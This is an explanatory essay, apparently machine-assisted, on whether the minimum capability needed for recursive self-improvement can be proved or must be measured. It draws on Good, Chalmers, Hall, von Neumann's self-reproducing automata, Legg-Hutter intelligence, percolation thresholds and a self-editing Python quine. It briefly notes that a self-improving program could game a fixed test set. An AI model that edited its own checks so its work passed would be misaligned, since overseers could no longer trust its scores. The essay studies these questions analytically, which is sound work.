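# Can the minimum intelligence needed for self-improvement be proved, or must it be measured?

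## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a program makes itself better at some task and also better at making the next improvement. Researchers have written about it since the 1950s, largely because it might carry machines far beyond human ability. A program too weak to improve its own code presumably can't start the process. It is an open question how capable the first program must be, and whether a theorem could establish that level or people would have to build programs and test them.

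Suppose a program solves programming problems and gets 600 right on a fixed set of a thousand. It can also edit its own source code, and every night it makes a batch of edits. One edit speeds up a search, so twenty more problems finish within the time limit. Another removes a check that looked redundant, and thirty answers go wrong. If the program is poor at programming, most nights' edits will lower its score, and because they also change the code that writes the edits, the next night's will probably be worse. If it is good enough, its score will rise. The threshold is the lowest level of ability at which the edits help more than they harm, assuming there is a single such level, which is not obvious.

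### Three levels of self-change

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted programs that change themselves into three levels, the lowest of which is self-modification. Computer viruses can alter their own code so that detection software no longer recognises them, and software companies use similar methods to make their products harder to reverse-engineer. Yampolskiy reserves "self-modification" for changes like these, which leave the underlying algorithm the same and improve nothing. It is more useful here to define self-modification as any change a program makes to its own code or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network), for better or worse.

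Self-improvement is self-modification that raises performance on a stated measure. Yampolskiy's example is the genetic algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The candidates get better, but the procedure that scores and copies them usually stays as the programmer wrote it, and progress slows once the easy improvements have been found.

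The definition is empty without the stated measure. Yampolskiy asks how anyone could rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, defines self-improvement so that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. The evaluator is often called the verifier, and it can be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. In the nightly case it is the set of a thousand problems, so an edit that made the program quicker at those problems and useless at everything else would pass as an improvement.

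At the third level, recursive self-improvement, the change also raises the program's ability to make further improvements. The first program in such a chain is the seed program, and each program that replaces an earlier one is a successor. Yampolskiy had no working example in 2015 and called the idea purely theoretical, but he described two systems that would not qualify. One buys more memory of a kind it already has, which makes it faster but no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a new and faster kind of memory. The other is a compiler-like program that rewrites source code to run faster and is applied to its own source. In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures, it gains 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more passes. The gains stop because the program gains speed but no new optimisation methods, and it soon exhausts the ones it started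 with.

A rising score therefore cannot establish recursion. If the nightly program goes from 600 problems to 640, it has improved itself. To find out whether the improvement was recursive, one would give the old and new versions the same code to work on and the same computing time, then compare their edits. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, another survey with the same main title, insists that repeated optimisation alone does not show that the optimiser got better.

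Yampolskiy's "purely theoretical" is now out of date. Chen and colleagues list programs that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such programs most readily rewrite the scaffold, the ordinary code that calls a language model, stores its results and gives it tools. Wen finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Nobody has yet shown self-improvement that runs without restriction or that reliably speeds up. Yampolskiy's definition requires nearly that much, since a truly recursive system in his sense escapes diminishing returns and makes larger improvements over time. It seems better to leave this requirement out of the definition, because whether the gains grow or fade is one of the things people want to find out.

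Companies and governments often use the term in yet another sense. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some AI companies apply it to any contribution that AI makes to improving models, and others only to AI that does the whole job by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the second meaning, equating the term with full automation of AI research. But a system can have either autonomy or recursion without the other. A laboratory where a person approves every edit may still be running a loop in which each version finds better edits than the last. A genetic algorithm that runs for a year without human involvement is fully autonomous, but it isn't recursive unless it changes its own procedure.

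### What the theorems assume

Four ideas from logic and computer science recur in attempts to prove something about the threshold.

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program, given the program's text as input. Alan Turing described one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one too, apart from its limited memory. Such a machine treats a program's text as data, so a program can read, copy and edit programs, including itself. Any universal computer can also simulate any other, though perhaps slowly. Two self-improving programs on two such machines may therefore differ in software, speed and memory, but their machines can compute the same things given enough time and storage.

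A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically. In arithmetic, for example, a few axioms about zero and adding one, together with the rules of logic, are enough to prove that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there are infinitely many primes. A proof in such a system is a list of lines, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by one of the rules. A short program can check a proof, but finding one can be far harder. This difference is important for programs that accept an edit only with a proof.

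In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic is incomplete if it is consistent (never proves both a statement and its negation). An incomplete system leaves some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. A consistent system of this strength also cannot prove its own consistency. These limits apply to claims about what a program will do, because such claims can be translated into claims about numbers.

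The last of the four is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. If you toss a coin a million times and record the results as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. Kolmogorov complexity is not a scale of intelligence, since pure noise scores highest.

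### Proved claims and measured claims

A claim is provable if it follows from stated premises, and empirical if its truth depends on how actual systems behave. For example, we can prove, without running anything, that no program can decide for every program whether that program will eventually stop. The claim that a particular set of edits will raise a system's score is empirical.

Many claims about self-improvement have a part of each kind. Go back to the nightly edits and let *p* be the share of them that help. Say that each helpful edit adds *g* points to the score and each harmful one subtracts *h*. The average change per edit is then

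*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*,

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*). If a harmful edit costs three times what a helpful one gains, more than 75% of the edits must be helpful. Now add a test suite that throws out nine in ten of the harmful edits and none of the helpful ones. The harm shrinks to a tenth, and the same algebra puts the threshold at about 23%. A mediocre programmer with a good verifier can clear a bar that a fairly good one without a verifier would miss.

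No experiment could overturn the algebra behind the theorem's threshold. But applying the threshold to a particular program requires values for *p*, *g* and *h* and the rejection rate of the tests, which come only from running the program. The theorem's assumptions also need checking, because they may not hold. Two edits that each help alone may do harm together, and in the recursive case *p* changes as the program does, which a formula with a fixed *p* ignores.

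Designers of self-improving programs are divided in a similar way. Yampolskiy describes one approach that searches through possible source code, up to a size limit, for a version with a provable advantage. The search is guaranteed to find such a version if one exists, but in practice it takes far too much computing. In the other approach, a program with some scientific competence engineers its own replacement and tests it. Yampolskiy also cites Nivel and Thórisson, who held that self-programming has to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable.

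### From Good's argument to an unknown minimum

In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) came close to posing the question. He said that once people had a "good enough" machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He did not say how good the machine had to be, but he guessed that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near a "critical size", a term John von Neumann also used for the complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines. The lecture also contains a version of the distinction between the second and third levels. For Good, a system learns if it modifies its procedure in light of experience and tends to improve it. He called the method it uses to make these changes a "type II" procedure. A system that improves this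 method is doing type II learning, and so on for higher types.

The better-known argument is Good's (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The definition puts the starting point well above human level, so even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that such a machine would be enough to start the process. It leaves open whether a much weaker machine would also be enough.

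The steps can also be disputed. The philosopher David Chalmers set them out as a formal argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) and identified the premise it depends on most, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis and saw several ways it might fail. For example, intelligence might correlate poorly with design ability, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. With returns diminishing at that rate, the total gain would stay below 22% no matter how many generations followed. Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It works for any capacity, such as programming ability, provided that more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems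 that have it.

Chalmers's most useful remark on the question of a minimum, made almost in passing, is that self-improvement need not begin at human level. A system far below that level could in principle go the whole way if it and its successors had the capacity to improve themselves or to design something significantly more intelligent. He adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this capacity, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent has it.

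Five years later Yampolskiy wrote, "We still don't know the minimum intelligence necessary for commencing the RSI process" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). He guessed that the minimum was comparable to human intelligence but, following Chalmers, did not rule out a lower level. He also considered that human-level intelligence might not be enough, since human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and have not worked out how it produces their intelligence. The comparison is loose, because an edit to a human genome takes decades to show its effect on an adult mind, whereas a program can change a line and rerun its tests in minutes. Yampolskiy himself lists easily edited code among the advantages that AI systems would have over people. He named the minimum size of the seed program as a second unknown. If it turned out to be very small, he thought, a brute-force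 search might find it without an intelligent designer.

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI. According to AISI, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Fortune reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a workshop where experts disagreed about how far this automation could go.

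## What a minimum level of intelligence could mean

Yampolskiy listed two unknowns, the minimum intelligence that recursive self-improvement requires and the minimum size of the seed program. The minimum intelligence depends on whether the program must improve itself once, improve in a way that speeds up later improvements, or keep improving forever. These three minimums and the minimum size make four, and a program can meet one without meeting another.

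### Four minimums

The smallest seed program is the one with the fewest bits that can start a chain of self-improvements. Shane Legg's theorem is relevant to this minimum because it shows that a program able to learn complex patterns must itself be complex. But length is a poor guide to ability. The brute-force search through source code that Yampolskiy describes needs only a short program, yet even with a size limit of 300 bits, it has more candidates to check than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program long enough to start the process in principle may therefore never finish one improvement in practice.

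The minimum ability needed for one successful improvement can be very low if the verifier is good. For example, a program could change one random character in a copy of its own source code, run a test suite on the copy, and adopt the change if the score goes up. If some one-character change would raise the score, such as changing a time limit from 10 seconds to 90, the program will eventually find it without understanding programming. Once no one-character change raises the score, the program can't improve further.

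Improvements compound when each one makes later ones larger or faster. The feedback ratio (the further improvement that one improvement produces, relative to the rising difficulty of progress) is then above 1. Yampolskiy's self-applied compiler improves itself, but its gains soon run out, so they don't compound in this sense.

Improvement can compound and still have a limit. Yampolskiy points out that computer scientists have completely solved checkers, so a program that plays it perfectly cannot get any better at it. If a program learned checkers and also revised its own training method, each version might for a while find better revisions faster than the last, but the gains would stop once it played perfectly.

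Improvement can also be unlimited without compounding. Suppose a program gains one point in its first round, half a point in its second, a third of a point in its third, and so on. The gains shrink every round, but their total eventually passes any number, unlike the total of the halving gains in Chalmers's example. Growth is slow, and the total takes 12,367 rounds to pass ten. Because unlimited improvement doesn't require compounding, the minimums can't simply be ranked from lowest to highest.

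Yampolskiy lists the speed of light and quantum noise among the limits on how much computing any device can do, so no physical machine could improve "without limit" in the literal sense. The phrase is more useful if it means that the program can keep improving until it reaches those physical limits, without being stopped earlier by a limit of its own.

### Hall's "universality"

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall asked whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this hypothetical level "universality", by analogy with universal computers. Perhaps learning has a similar level, above which any learner can eventually learn whatever any other can.

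Hall distinguished universality from the ability to build an equal and from speed. If people build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and it builds another, the chain can go on forever without anyone getting smarter. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level program, faster hardware would let the same software produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But the software would still have whatever limits on learning it started with.

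He gave three arguments against universality. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. People learn in set phases, as with language, and then level off. And nobody has seen a human mind improve itself at an accelerating rate. This is decent evidence about brains but weaker evidence about programs, because a program, unlike a chimpanzee, can have access to its own design.

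The next argument is based on the history of AI. By 2007 researchers had spent fifty years trying to build general learners. According to Hall, the programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area fixed in advance, and the general ones "learned" only when someone programmed them. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest, but they stalled after a promising start. Sceptics concluded that unbounded self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". This argument is weaker now, because the old programs failed due to their particular methods. Hall supported the argument by observing that automatic programming had largely disappeared as a field, but AI agents now write and run much of the code in AI research.

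The last of the three concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner brings to its data. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn a line from two points, but it will never learn a curve. In general, stronger assumptions let a learner learn faster but narrow the range of things it can learn. If its assumptions are fixed, any learner fast enough to be useful therefore seems to be limited in what it can learn, but a program that can rewrite itself may be able to change them.

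On the other side, Hall pointed to evolution. Like AM, it builds on the structures it finds, and each addition enlarges the space it must search. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't, so some mechanism must keep the search manageable as complexity grows. Programmers might be able to copy that mechanism.

Hall also argued from human uniqueness. Chimpanzees have almost the same genes as humans, but there are only about 100,000 of them, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet by Hall's account their technology barely changed in 100,000 years. He thought such a large difference in results required a difference in kind, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would explain it. But a small difference in ability can also produce a large difference in results, if one species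 accumulates knowledge over generations and the other loses it.

Hall found the scientific community the most persuasive case. An individual scientist has a limited memory, gets set in their ways and eventually dies. The community outlives its members, replaces its assumptions and has no visible upper bound on what it can learn. Hall gave the same answer on inductive bias, because individuals often have the wrong assumptions but a community can search through many sets of them. He concluded that universality is possible, because if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

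He thought that human-level AIs would have to match research scientists, not just average minds, and that "there must be a community of them" before self-improvement could compound without limit. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower.

The figures behind "research scientists" are shaky. Hall wrote that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, a figure he took from a website, and that this agrees with the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. On the usual IQ scale, only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more, and the top 1% begins near 135. More seriously, the share of people working in science depends on how many posts a society pays for and who gets an education. The share was far smaller in 1700, but that does not mean science then required a far higher IQ. Hall conceded some of this in footnotes, where he assumed that scientists below the top 1% and non-scientists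 within it cancel out, and noted that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. IQ also ranks people against other people, and people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. A program can score very high on one subtest and very low on the next, so it is unclear what an IQ of 140 would mean for an AI.

The word "must" is also a problem. If a community of scientists can improve without limit, then such a community is sufficient, but something less might be too. Hall himself suggested that evolution may be a second example of universality, and evolution has no intelligence, only a planet full of organisms and billions of years. Enough time and material can apparently substitute for ability. Hall also allowed that someone might find a more elegant mechanism than a community of human-scale minds.

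Even the scientific community may not be intelligent enough for self-improvement. A few centuries of science without a visible limit don't show that there is none. Science also may not be self-improvement in the strict sense. Yampolskiy says that when programmers use ever better tools to build better AI, this isn't really self-improvement, because the programmers themselves stay the same.

An online essay, *AI self-improvement is possible*, puts the starting level much lower than Hall did. The author concludes that human brains improve themselves during childhood, with simple systems building more capable ones, and that AI could likewise start from below human ability. The argument begins with the fact that human children learn basic actions such as walking more slowly than other animals do. The author argues that deeper neural networks can't be the reason, since human reaction times are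 similar to those of animals of our size. The author also thinks it unlikely that a better design takes longer to train, because exceptionally smart adults were mostly ahead as children too.

The essay also disputes a view it attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, that self-improving intelligence soon levels off because returns diminish. It argues that the biological changes between early mammals and early apes were greater than those between early apes and humans, yet the later changes increased intelligence more.

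The essay argues by elimination, so its conclusion is weaker if it missed an alternative. A commenter suggested one: much of the brain's growth has to wait until after birth because a baby's head must fit through the birth canal. Children also have parents and teachers who are already at the level the children are growing toward, help that a seed program might not have.

### Four forms a theorem could take

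Much of the trouble with Hall's conclusion comes from treating a sufficient level as a necessary one. A theorem about the threshold could make any of four claims:

- There is a threshold, so that self-improvement fails below some level and works above it. The proof need not reveal what the level is.
- Level *L* is necessary, so that self-improvement fails everywhere below it.
- Level *L* is sufficient, so that self-improvement works there and everywhere above.
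- The threshold is exactly *L*.

A single threshold might not exist. Suppose programs at level 5 have simple code and can improve it. Programs at level 6 are better at most things, but their code is too tangled for them to improve, and programs at level 7 are clever enough to untangle it. If everything below 5 fails and everything above 7 works, then level 5 is necessary and level 7 is sufficient, but no single level is both. To prove that a threshold exists, you would have to show that greater ability never makes a program unable to improve itself.

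Percolation theory, a branch of probability, has examples of all four claims. One problem is whether an infinite square grid of pipes contains an infinite network of connected open pipes when each pipe is open independently with probability *p*. Raising *p* only opens more pipes, so it can't break a network that already exists. Bollobás and Riordan (2006), in *A short proof of the Harris-Kesten Theorem*, explain that for any given *p* the probability of an infinite network is either 0 or 1. Together these facts guarantee that a threshold exists, without giving its value.

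The threshold is exactly 1/2. In 1960 Theodore Harris proved that there is no infinite network at *p* = 1/2, so percolation needs a higher *p*. Twenty years later Harry Kesten proved that every *p* above 1/2 is enough. This value comes from a symmetry between the grid and a second grid, shifted by half a square so that each of its pipes crosses one pipe of the first. A pipe in the second grid is open exactly when the pipe it crosses is closed. In any rectangle, exactly one of two things happens: an open path crosses the first grid from left to right, or an open path crosses the second from top to bottom. At *p* = 1/2 the two grids are statistically identical, so in a suitable rectangle each crossing has probability exactly 1/2. Bollobás and Riordan warn that it is easy to mistake this argument for a complete proof. Mathematicians believed the answer for years before Kesten proved it.

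Suppose instead that all the pipes are open and each junction is open with probability *p*. A threshold exists for the same reason as before, but the helpful symmetry is gone and nobody has an exact value. Van den Berg and Ermakov proved that the threshold is above 0.556, as *New methods to bound the critical probability in fractal percolation* (2012) reports. The best proved upper bound cited in *Weakly constrained-degree percolation on the hypercubic lattice* (2020) is Wierman's, at 0.6795. Computed estimates are far more precise. Mertens (2021), in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*, lists estimates from 0.590 in 1964, with an uncertainty of 0.010, to 0.59274605079210 in 2015. The most precise ones come from exact calculations on narrow grids, which researchers extrapolate to the infinite grid without a proof that the extrapolation is valid.

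A study can also combine proof and measurement, as Riordan and Walters did in *Rigorous confidence intervals for critical probabilities*. They divided the grid into large squares. A pair of neighbouring squares passes their test if the largest open clusters in the two squares join up. A theorem guarantees an infinite network if a pair passes with probability at least 86.39%. The test involves only a finite patch of the grid, so a computer can simulate it. They ran 400 simulations at a chosen *p* and required at least 378 passes. If the true probability were below 86.39%, the chance of so many passes would be less than one in six million. This gave an upper bound on the threshold, and a similar calculation on a related grid gave the lower bound. They concluded, with 99.9999% confidence, that the threshold lies between 0.5925 and 0.5930, assuming only that the computer's random numbers behave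 like truly random ones.

For self-improvement, the equivalent would be a theorem that a chain of successors will continue if some test on a few generations succeeds often enough. People could then run the test. The exact minimum would probably be harder to find. The pipe and junction problems are nearly the same, but only one has a symmetry that lets us find its exact value, and self-improving programs may not have such a symmetry.

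### What would the level be a level of?

Percolation has another advantage, which is that *p* is a plain number with an agreed meaning. The best-known attempt to define a comparable number for intelligence is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment is anything computable that responds to actions with observations and rewards, where the total reward can't exceed 1. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins money for a correct guess. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

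Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all such environments *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58 next. An intelligence test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

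The measure favours agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and chooses the action that does best on average, has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because *K* is uncomputable.

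*K* depends on the choice of universal computer, called the reference machine, by up to a fixed number of bits. This difference often doesn't matter when comparing long strings, but *K* is an exponent in this formula, so a change of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Yampolskiy's pair of programs, one better at chess and one at poker, shows what this does to a ranking. Say the chess specialist expects a reward of 0.9 from chess and 0.3 from poker, the poker specialist expects the reverse, and they do equally well at everything else. All the other terms cancel, and the chess specialist's lead is

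0.6 × (2^(−*K*(chess)) − 2^(−*K*(poker))).

The specialist whose game has the shorter program is therefore more intelligent. On a reference machine with a built-in instruction for setting up a chessboard, chess might have the shorter program. If the machine instead had an instruction for shuffling and dealing cards, poker might, so the ranking of the two specialists could reverse without either player changing.

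Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the dependence on the reference machine is nearly as bad as possible. For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built around one machine can score close to the minimum on another. One of their constructions uses an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.9 would then pick out the same agents.

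Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the score would leave out whether a program has access to its own code, which it needs to improve itself. Two programs that behave identically in every environment have equal scores, because the formula treats an agent as a fixed rule for choosing actions and ignores how the rule is stored. But if one can edit its source file and the other can only exchange text through an interface, only the first can modify itself. So no score on this scale is sufficient by itself. Leike and Hutter's work gives another reason for doubt, since a stored list of AIXI's moves for a long enough opening period would score almost as well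 as AIXI but have no general ability to write code. A high score doesn't seem necessary either, because a program that was superb at rewriting code and useless at everything else would rank low, as Deep Blue does.

A narrower scale, such as the share of a fixed set of programming problems that a program solves, does not depend on a reference machine. It also fits Chalmers's point that the argument for an intelligence explosion works with any capacity that feeds back into itself. But somebody has to choose the problems. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of general ability has no definite meaning until one states the family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and the limits on computing, memory, data, time and tools. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as general.

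A theorem about a threshold for self-improvement has to specify a little more than that. For the program that edits its own code every night, the list might read as follows:

- the scale of ability: the number of problems solved out of a thousand;
- the environment: that fixed set of problems, on a computer where the program can read its own source code;
- the resources: eight hours a night on one machine, with a stated amount of memory;
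- the permitted modifications: any edit to the source code, but none to the problems or to the code that marks the answers;
- the verifier: a test suite that rejects a stated share of harmful edits and lets a stated share of helpful ones through;
- the meaning of "works": for example, a 95% chance that after a hundred nights the program solves more problems than it did at the start, and finds better edits than the original would in the same time.

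## Describing and rewriting one's own program

Living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and their distant descendants are often more complicated. This suggests that a builder does not always have to be more complicated than what it builds. Yet a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to follow the description, which ought to make the builder more complicated. If that were always true, each machine in a chain of successors would be simpler than the last, and no level of ability would be enough to start self-improvement.

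### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, reconciled the two observations by supposing that there is a minimum level of complication, below which a machine can build only machines less complicated than itself and above which it can build machines at least as complicated. He repeated the claim in lectures published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), where he guessed that the critical size is "in the millions" of parts for machines built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part. He had no good estimate, and he warned that the number depends on how one defines the parts. By "complication" he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things, which he admitted nobody knew how to measure.

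He supported the claim with a design for a machine that reproduces itself. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of parts, such as girders, switches, muscles that contract when stimulated, and tools that weld or cut connections. It contains three devices. The constructor, A, reads a tape that describes some machine X and builds X from the surrounding parts, using up the tape as it goes. The copier, B, turns one tape into two identical tapes. The controller, C, operates the others in this order:

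1. B makes two copies of the tape that describes X.
2. A builds X, using up one of the copies.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

So far X can be any machine. Von Neumann then let X be A + B + C. Given a tape that describes A + B + C, this machine builds another A + B + C and attaches a copy of the tape, so the new machine can do the same.

The machine uses the tape in two ways, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself, then describe that description, and so on forever. The constructor follows the tape as instructions, and the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them. The design isn't circular either, since A, B and C work for any X, and one can specify them fully before choosing X.

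The tape can also describe a fourth device, D, which might do anything. A parent that lacks D but holds this tape will build a child that has it. Von Neumann regarded the description of a machine as no less complicated than the machine, so the parent's tape already contained D's complexity. New complexity has to come from changes to the tape. A random change to the description of D gives the child a different fourth device, which it passes on to its own offspring, while a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the child unable to reproduce.

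The design proves that machines can build their equals, so it gives a sufficient size, but not a necessary one. Von Neumann wrote that he could not show his constructions were optimal or his assumptions minimal. Much smaller designs are enough for copying alone. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that Langton and Byl designed far simpler self-reproducing loops in the 1980s by giving up the ability to build anything else. Von Neumann kept that ability because, according to the history *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted machines that could reproduce, do arbitrary useful work, and take on more complex work as they evolved. The other half of his claim, that every machine below some size can build only simpler ones, rests on the intuition about machine tools, and he did not prove it.

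Hall argued by analogy with self-reproduction. Engineers have never built a factory that reproduces itself, and without living cells to look at, people might conclude that it was impossible. By the same reasoning, decades of failure to build a program that learns without limit don't show that nobody can. Hall imagined a universal "concept constructor" in the mind, comparable to von Neumann's A. The analogy weakens the argument from past failure, but it is poor evidence that such a constructor exists, because forming a new concept might take a good deal of understanding, while copying a tape takes none.

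### Programs that print themselves

Self-reproduction is much easier for programs, because a program is already a piece of text. The main result is the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states roughly that for any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R that, given any input *w*, does what A would do given the text of R and *w*. So if a program can do some job on the text of any program, another program can do that job on its own text.

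To prove the theorem, let F be a program that takes the text of any program M and writes out a new program with these instructions: "Given *w*, run M on M's own text and call the result *r*. Then run A on *r* and *w*." When F is given its own text, it writes out a program R with these instructions: "Given *w*, run F on F's own text and call the result *r*. Then run A on *r* and *w*." Running F on its own text produces R, so *r* is the text of R. R therefore runs A on R's own text and *w*, as the theorem requires.

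If A simply prints its first input, then R prints its own source code. Programmers call this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string `s` plays the role of von Neumann's tape. When the program prints `s`, Python replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of `s` and `%%` with a single `%`. The program thus uses the string twice, as the template and as the text inserted into it.

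The proof requires only that programs in a language can put text together and can run another program when given its text. Every universal language allows both, so the theorem holds for C and Java as well as for Python. Most programs can get their own text more easily by opening the file that contains it, but then they depend on an operating system to supply the file. By Kleene's theorem, a program can get its own text without that help. It can also edit the text. If A changes its first input and prints the result, then R prints an edited version of itself.

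The quine above is 41 characters long, far short of millions of parts. Most of the gap comes from what we choose to count. The Python interpreter does the constructor's work, and the 41 characters don't include its hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Von Neumann foresaw this difficulty and said that anyone who chooses parts that are too large and capable has defined the problem away.

Access to its own text also doesn't guarantee that a program can find the best edit. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to prove that no program can find the shortest equivalent of every program. If one could, we could write a program R that uses it to list shortest-possible programs until it finds one longer than R, and then does whatever that program does. R would behave the same way as that program but be shorter, so that program couldn't have been the shortest possible.

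### Improvement without intelligence

A small change to the quine gives a program that improves itself:

```
n = 1000000
s = 'n = %d\ns = %r\nfor i in range(n): pass\nprint(s %% (max(n - 1, 0), s))'
for i in range(n): pass
print(s % (max(n - 1, 0), s))
```

The third line is a needless delay that counts through a million numbers and does nothing with them. The last line prints the whole program again with `n` reduced by one. If you save the output and run it, you get a version with `n` equal to 999,998, and so on. Each version does the same job as the one before in one fewer step, so each is an improvement when measured by running time. After a million runs the delay is gone, and the program is an ordinary quine that prints itself unchanged.

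This is recursive self-improvement in a weak sense. The delay comes before the edit, so each version produces its successor slightly sooner than the previous one did. As a result, the first half of the edits take three-quarters of the total counting.

Nobody would call this program intelligent. It doesn't search for improvements or test them, and it would make the same edit whether or not the edit helped. If the programmer had written `n + 1` instead of `n - 1`, the program would have had the same structure but kept getting slower. The minimum for self-modification alone is therefore very low. A program needs only three structural features: access to its own text, a rule for changing that text, and something that runs the result. To improve, it also needs a rule that moves the score in the right direction, and here the programmer had already chosen one.

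The slower variant is close to an example by Peter de Blanc, which McCabe (2008) quotes in *Is there a model for RSI?*. De Blanc imagined a machine that copies itself and raises a model number by one in each copy. He meant it as a counterexample to the assumption that a machine can't produce a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity. The descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines have descriptions below any given length, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine, even though none is better at any task.

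One could object that the delay-removing program doesn't really modify itself. If it kept `n` in a separate settings file and lowered the number there, it would speed up in the same way, but its code would never change. In a mailing-list post, *A model of RSI*, Denis (2008) argued more generally that there is no substantial difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Denis was replying to Matt Mahoney, who had just announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program. Mahoney agreed that the definition can't depend on the distinction between code and data. He suggested requiring instead that the system use no outside information that was unavailable at the start, and that it know its goal and how to test its progress. The delay-removing program uses no outside information, but it has no test, so it would fail Mahoney's definition even though it gets faster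 every time.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues look for the minimum in introspection, which they define as a program's capacity to simulate its own operation and choose modifications accordingly. They propose it as the counterpart, for self-improving AI, of von Neumann's critical size.

Their construction chains together three components, each of which must always finish its work:

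- a simulator, which runs the text of a given program for at most *T* steps and records what happens;
- an evaluator, which reads the record and gives a verdict, such as a score;
- a modifier, which takes the verdict and the program's text and writes a new text.

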